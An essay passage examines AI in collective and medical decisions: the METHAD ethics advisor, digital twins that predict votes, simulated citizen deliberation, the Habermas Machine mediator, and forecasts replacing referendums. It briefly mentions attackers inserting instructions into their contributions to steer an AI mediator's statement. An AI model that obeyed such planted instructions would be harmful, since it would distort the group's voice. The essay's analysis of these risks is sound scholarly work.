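Article 22 gives the affected person a right she can invoke herself, whereas the oversight duties bind developers and courts. Wang and colleagues stress this difference because the job seekers in their study valued an appeal more than twice as much as an independent bias audit. New York City requires such an audit for hiring software. It also requires employers to explain how to request an alternative process, but not to provide one.

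It is less clear whether Europeans have a right to a human judge. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, but its drafters had no reason to say that the judge must be human. *AI in the Courtroom* argues that courts should read the guarantee in light of human dignity, which AI judges would put at risk if people were no longer heard or judged by a human who could empathize with them.

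### A committee that only advises

Suppose Ms. P's children can't agree about the ventilator and the doctors ask the hospital's ethics committee for help. In many hospitals the committee can only recommend, so it has less authority than the cook's referee. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, a proof-of-concept program that gives this kind of advice.

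METHAD uses three principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program was trained on a set of clinical cases. Someone enters the patient's condition and preferences as numbers, and the program represents these and other factors as a network in which each factor raises or lowers others by a certain weight. It then returns a score from 0 (against the treatment) to 1 (in favour).

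Suppose the committee would have advised against continuing, and METHAD returns 0.3, which also means advising against it. To get that result, someone had to enter a number for Ms. P's wishes, and her children disagree about what she wanted. The committee would have asked each of them what she said and when. It might have discovered that the elder son had misunderstood the prognosis, or that a nurse had heard something from Ms. P that nobody had written down. A committee can also propose options it wasn't asked about. If the doctors asked only whether to stop ventilation, it might suggest continuing for a two-week trial, with agreement beforehand on what would count as improvement.

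It is also unclear what accuracy means for such a program. Researchers can at least check a preference predictor against the patient's own stated choice. To score METHAD, they need people to judge the test cases first, so a high score may show only that METHAD agrees with those people. If they shared a prejudice, METHAD could learn it and still score well.

The replies mostly came from other ethicists. Coin and Dubljević's *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (2022) compares METHAD with a rival model that judges the agent, the deed and the consequences. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, an ethicist objects that an AI told to save money by refusing treatment to diabetics with heart disease couldn't stop itself. The criticism is fair for a program that turns fixed inputs into a score, but a current language model can easily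 produce the same objection. Meier told the same outlet that his group hadn't aimed to develop a product to replace human decision-making. Meier and Hein's *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (2023) still reported that nobody had handed ethical decisions over to machines.

Newer programs could take over more of the committee's work by asking the children questions or proposing the two-week trial, but they couldn't promise the elder son that the doctors would keep to it. It is also uncertain whether committees do this work well. The pooled trials of family support in intensive care, which included ethics consultations, found no reduction in relatives' distress. If a committee only reads the file, votes and sends the family its decision, METHAD could do most of the same work.

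## Predicting citizens' views instead of asking them to deliberate

Suppose a town of 10,000 voters has to decide whether to close its high street to cars. The council could hold a referendum, invite written comments, or pick a few dozen residents by lot to study the question and recommend an answer. A program that could predict what each resident thinks might replace any of these, by casting the residents' votes, writing their comments, or simulating residents arguing with one another.

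César Hidalgo proposed a system of this kind in 2018 and called it augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places the idea between representative and direct democracy. Someone who votes for a party has to accept all its policies, including those she dislikes. She could avoid this by voting on every policy herself, but few people have time to study hundreds of proposals. Under augmented democracy, she would train a software agent, or digital twin, to learn her preferences and either help her make these choices or make them for her.

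Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of the idea with data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 267 volunteers repeatedly chose between two proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates. The researchers fine-tuned language models on the choices of half the volunteers and predicted the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were right 65 to 77% of the time even when both proposals came from the same candidate, so they weren't just predicting party loyalty.

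The models behind these twins used only general facts about the people they predicted, such as age, education, politics and where they lived, so two people with the same profile got the same predictions. That makes the twins more like a PPP than a P4. Their predictions were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for people without one.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The answers of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in the proposals' overall popularity. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%.

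### How closely a model can match a citizen

A program that knows more about each person can do better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to a long-running national survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. In the early result, the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites this figure, which also encouraged Earp and colleagues about the P4.

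Park and colleagues have since updated the study with a newer model and more kinds of data. The last column of the table shows each score divided by the 79.5% that people scored when they repeated the survey.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
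| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

A program that gives everybody the same answers already reaches 75%, so a figure like 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Still, predictions based on both interviews and surveys close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a similar result for digital twins built from more than 500 answers per person, which were right 71.7% of the time, or about 88% of people's own consistency.

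Better data also made the simulations fairer. With only demographic facts, the model's accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. With interviews and surveys, the gap was 5.2 points. These groups differed by the same amount in how consistently they repeated their own answers. The gaps by gender were negligible.

The simulated population's answers still varied less than real people's and followed ideology more closely. In games with real money, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone would behave like the average participant. A town should therefore be careful about using simulations to predict, say, how much residents would really give up for cleaner air.

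The council can learn which side has a majority even if the program misjudges many residents. Suppose 56% of voters favour closing the street, and the program is right about 75% of supporters and 75% of opponents. It will predict that 53% are in favour, so it will identify the majority correctly despite misjudging 2,500 people. If it is instead right about 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, its overall accuracy is almost the same, but it will predict that only 48% are in favour. A difference in accuracy like the one between liberals and conservatives in Brazil could therefore reverse the result. Statisticians can correct for this bias, but they have to ask real residents to measure it.

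### Predicting where a discussion would lead

A town that holds an assembly expects some residents to change their minds, so a program that replaced the assembly would have to predict what residents would think after hearing the arguments.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared simulations with a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 agents from survey records collected before the deliberation, giving each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated this with six language models.

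Among panel members who took a side, 57% favoured resuming construction at the start and 59% at the end. The agents' support ranged from 29% to 89% at the start, depending on the model, and from 31% to 49% after the debates. All six simulations would therefore have recommended the opposite of what the real panel did. Assuming that nobody would change sides would have been far more accurate.

The debates looked convincing because the agents gave reasons and responded to one another. But the results were similar when the researchers let each agent see only its own earlier remarks. Agents were also less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. Jang and colleagues suggest that such debates may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting what a public would decide.

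This was a hard test, because the researchers knew only five facts about each respondent and used short debates in place of a three-day session with experts. But *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) also found that none of five leading models reproduced how people revise their opinions after receiving balanced information. The models failed mostly on questions tied to political identity.

Predicting existing opinions is easier. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted which of two groups was more supportive of a view 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. In another part of their study, Jang and colleagues found that simulated Koreans got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons. The European system had the advantage of being trained on the same families of surveys it was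 tested on. With good data, programs can predict existing opinions fairly well, but there is little evidence that they can predict how a discussion would change them.

### Deferring to a discussion one took no part in

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues against letting even a real assembly of residents decide for everyone else. The argument applies more strongly to a simulated assembly, even if programs become able to predict what a real one would conclude.

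She considers two reasons why other residents might defer to the assembly. The first is that its members have studied the question. But traffic experts have studied it more, and if knowledge entitles people to a say, it is hard to see why uninformed residents should vote on anything. The second is that the members are like everyone else, because the council picked them at random. But if the assembly splits 60 to 40, residents who weren't there can't tell which side they would have joined. A week of briefings also makes the members less like other residents.

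Lafont thinks the underlying question is "whether the counterfactual or the actual people should rule". She argues that reforms are democratic only if the actual people come to accept them. Citizens force laws on one another, so they owe one another reasons. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) compares them to a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if she is certain that he is wrong, she should answer his objections, because otherwise he can only obey.

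A shopkeeper may fear that closing the street will ruin him. He can learn from a forecast of his neighbours' views that he is outnumbered, but the forecast doesn't give him their reasons or a chance to change their minds. A program could list likely reasons, but nobody would have had to defend them to him.

An accurate digital twin weakens one part of Lafont's argument. She objects to "blind deference", meaning deference to someone without any reason to expect that they would decide as you would if you were informed and had thought about it. Residents have no such reason to trust an assembly's majority, but they would have an excellent reason to trust a twin that reliably predicts their considered views. Lafont accepts delegation in general, so she can't reject the twin merely because it votes for its owner.

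But she also argues that to make a decision your own, you have to fit it into your other beliefs, and nobody can do that for you. Suppose the twin votes to close the street because its owner cares about clean air. If the owner never learns this, she can't ask whether she should also support a ban on wood stoves, and she can't explain her vote to the shopkeeper. This loss is serious on a question that divides the town, but much smaller on the thirtieth item of a long ballot, which she would probably have left blank.

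### The reply from results

People who judge procedures by their results can answer that real votes fall short of the ideal Lafont compares the program with. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a response to her work, points out that citizens often know little about politics and seem to decide for weak reasons. Many also don't vote. Suppose again that 56% of the town's voters want to close the street, but only 25% of them turn out, compared with 35% of the opponents. The proposal then loses by 1,540 votes to 1,400. A good prediction for all 10,000 residents would be closer to what they want than the referendum result.

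Predicting citizens' views is the best case for prediction, because it doesn't require a program that can determine what is good for people. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examines AI that votes on behalf of people who abstain, and finds that some voting methods are less affected by the AI's errors than ordinary majority rule.

But unlike Ms. P, people who stay at home on polling day could have voted, and they may have stayed away because they didn't care or were happy to leave the matter to others. Casting predicted votes for them gives them an influence they declined to use. It would be better to find out why people abstain and make voting easier for those who wanted to vote.

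The town could also decide democratically to rely on forecasts. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, argues that there are many reasonable positions between endorsing every law oneself and deferring blindly to others. According to Lafont, he holds that citizens can govern themselves on two levels, by choosing the decision rule together and then supplying its inputs. Residents might adopt a forecasting system by referendum, then train and correct their own twins.

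In reply to an argument of this kind, Lafont says that free consent isn't enough, because people who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy even if they can later change their minds. The comparison is fair for a system that aims at correct decisions whatever citizens think, but less fair for one that follows citizens' own views, since a dictator need not follow them. Goodin's reply therefore works for twins, provided residents can inspect them and abolish the system. Residents would also need to hold real votes now and then to check whether the forecasts were still accurate.

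### Helping people deliberate

A program can instead help people reach a view together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in the United Kingdom, typically of five people, used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each discussion had four steps:

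1. Participants privately write a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each participant would rank them, and the machine selects drafts by simulating an election.
3. Participants rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and participants rank the new versions.

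The mediator thus contains a preference predictor, but its predictions only determine which draft statements participants see. Participants still rank the statements and can criticize them.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as a human mediator, with training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. More importantly, groups became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the difference between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after groups used the AI mediator, but did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions.

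The criticisms also affected the statements. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. The researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. This is better evidence of the minority's influence on the text than a survey in which its members said they felt heard.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the mediator cannot check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

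The participants never talked to one another, only to the machine. Tessler and colleagues concede that this may lose the relationships people can build in person. *Computation and Deliberation*, a *Communications of the ACM* comment on the study, argues that AI should support this human side of deliberation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) gives some reason to think that talking with other people matters. In 4,088 conversations about policy, each between one person and a language model, participants' views ended up slightly further apart. Views on the same questions had moved closer together in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue with one another. The participants and settings also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

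Later work has also examined how a mediator might treat people unequally. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that the mediator's predictions may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English, whose views would then count for less in the simulated election. Gudiño-Rosero studies attackers who add instructions to their contributions to steer the group statement.

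Habermolt, a public website, goes further towards replacing citizens' own deliberation. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and joins discussions while she is away. The agent writes opinions for her and ranks possible group statements. Its contributions stand by default, but a weekly e-mail highlights one that may misrepresent her, and she can rewrite or withdraw it.

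The agents tended to sound alike. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, but there were only 33 such opinions. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The agents therefore probably expressed little of what set their users apart, and users who ignore the e-mails will never correct their agents. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends building systems that help citizens express and understand views, not systems that speak for them.

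### Cancelling a vote

Suppose the town's program gives a 99% chance that residents will vote to close the high street, and such forecasts have been right 99 times out of 100. The council cancels the referendum and closes the street.

Ordinary polls can already predict the majority's view with this much certainty. If 56% of a random sample of 400 residents say they favour closing the street, the council can be about 99% sure that most residents do, as long as people answer honestly. Towns could have cancelled many votes and relied on polls instead, but we don't treat a poll as a decision, and a more accurate forecast doesn't change that.

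How much the town loses depends partly on whose decision it was. If the council could lawfully have closed the street without a referendum, the forecast is only advice to politicians, whom residents can still vote out. But if the law gives the decision to the residents, even a correct forecast does not mean they have made it, just as correctly predicting the lottery's result would not mean that anyone had drawn it.

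If the council cancels the vote, the town also loses the campaign. A forecast made in January for a vote in June has to include a guess about five months of argument that would then never happen. During the campaign, the shopkeeper might have proposed closing the street only at weekends, and many people on both sides might have preferred that, but the program predicted only how residents would answer the question on the ballot.

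If the town cancels a vote because of a forecast, nobody will find out whether the forecast was wrong. If it cancels 30 votes based on forecasts that are each 99% certain, there is about a 26% chance that at least one would have gone the other way. A council that wanted a particular result could also tamper with a forecasting program more easily than with paper ballots that officials count while both sides watch.

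Publishing the forecast and still holding the vote avoids most of these problems, but the forecast can change the result. A proposal that 5,600 residents support and 4,400 oppose would pass if everyone voted, but it would fail by 4,400 votes to 4,200 if a quarter of its supporters stayed home because they thought they had already won.

The town would lose more self-rule if the vote were cancelled than Ms. P's family would if their meeting were cancelled, because Ms. P can't take part whether or not the family meets. Her doctors have to rely on somebody's guess about what she would want, and the program's guess may be the best. The council can't justify relying on a prediction in this way, because it can ask the residents.

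In other respects, the family loses more than the residents do. Each child has a third of the say and might persuade the others, while each resident has one vote in 10,000. The children also lose a chance to stand by their mother and one another, whereas most of the residents are strangers. But the family also has more to gain, because the program could spare the children two terrible evenings, while it would save a resident only a short walk to the polling station.

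In British local elections, if only one candidate stands for a seat, officials declare that candidate elected without a poll. Most people accept this because someone else could have stood. The town could similarly announce its forecast and cancel the referendum unless, say, 200 residents sign a petition to hold it. In Ms. P's family, one child's objection should be enough to bring back the meeting, but a town needs a higher threshold so that one resident can't force votes on minor issues.
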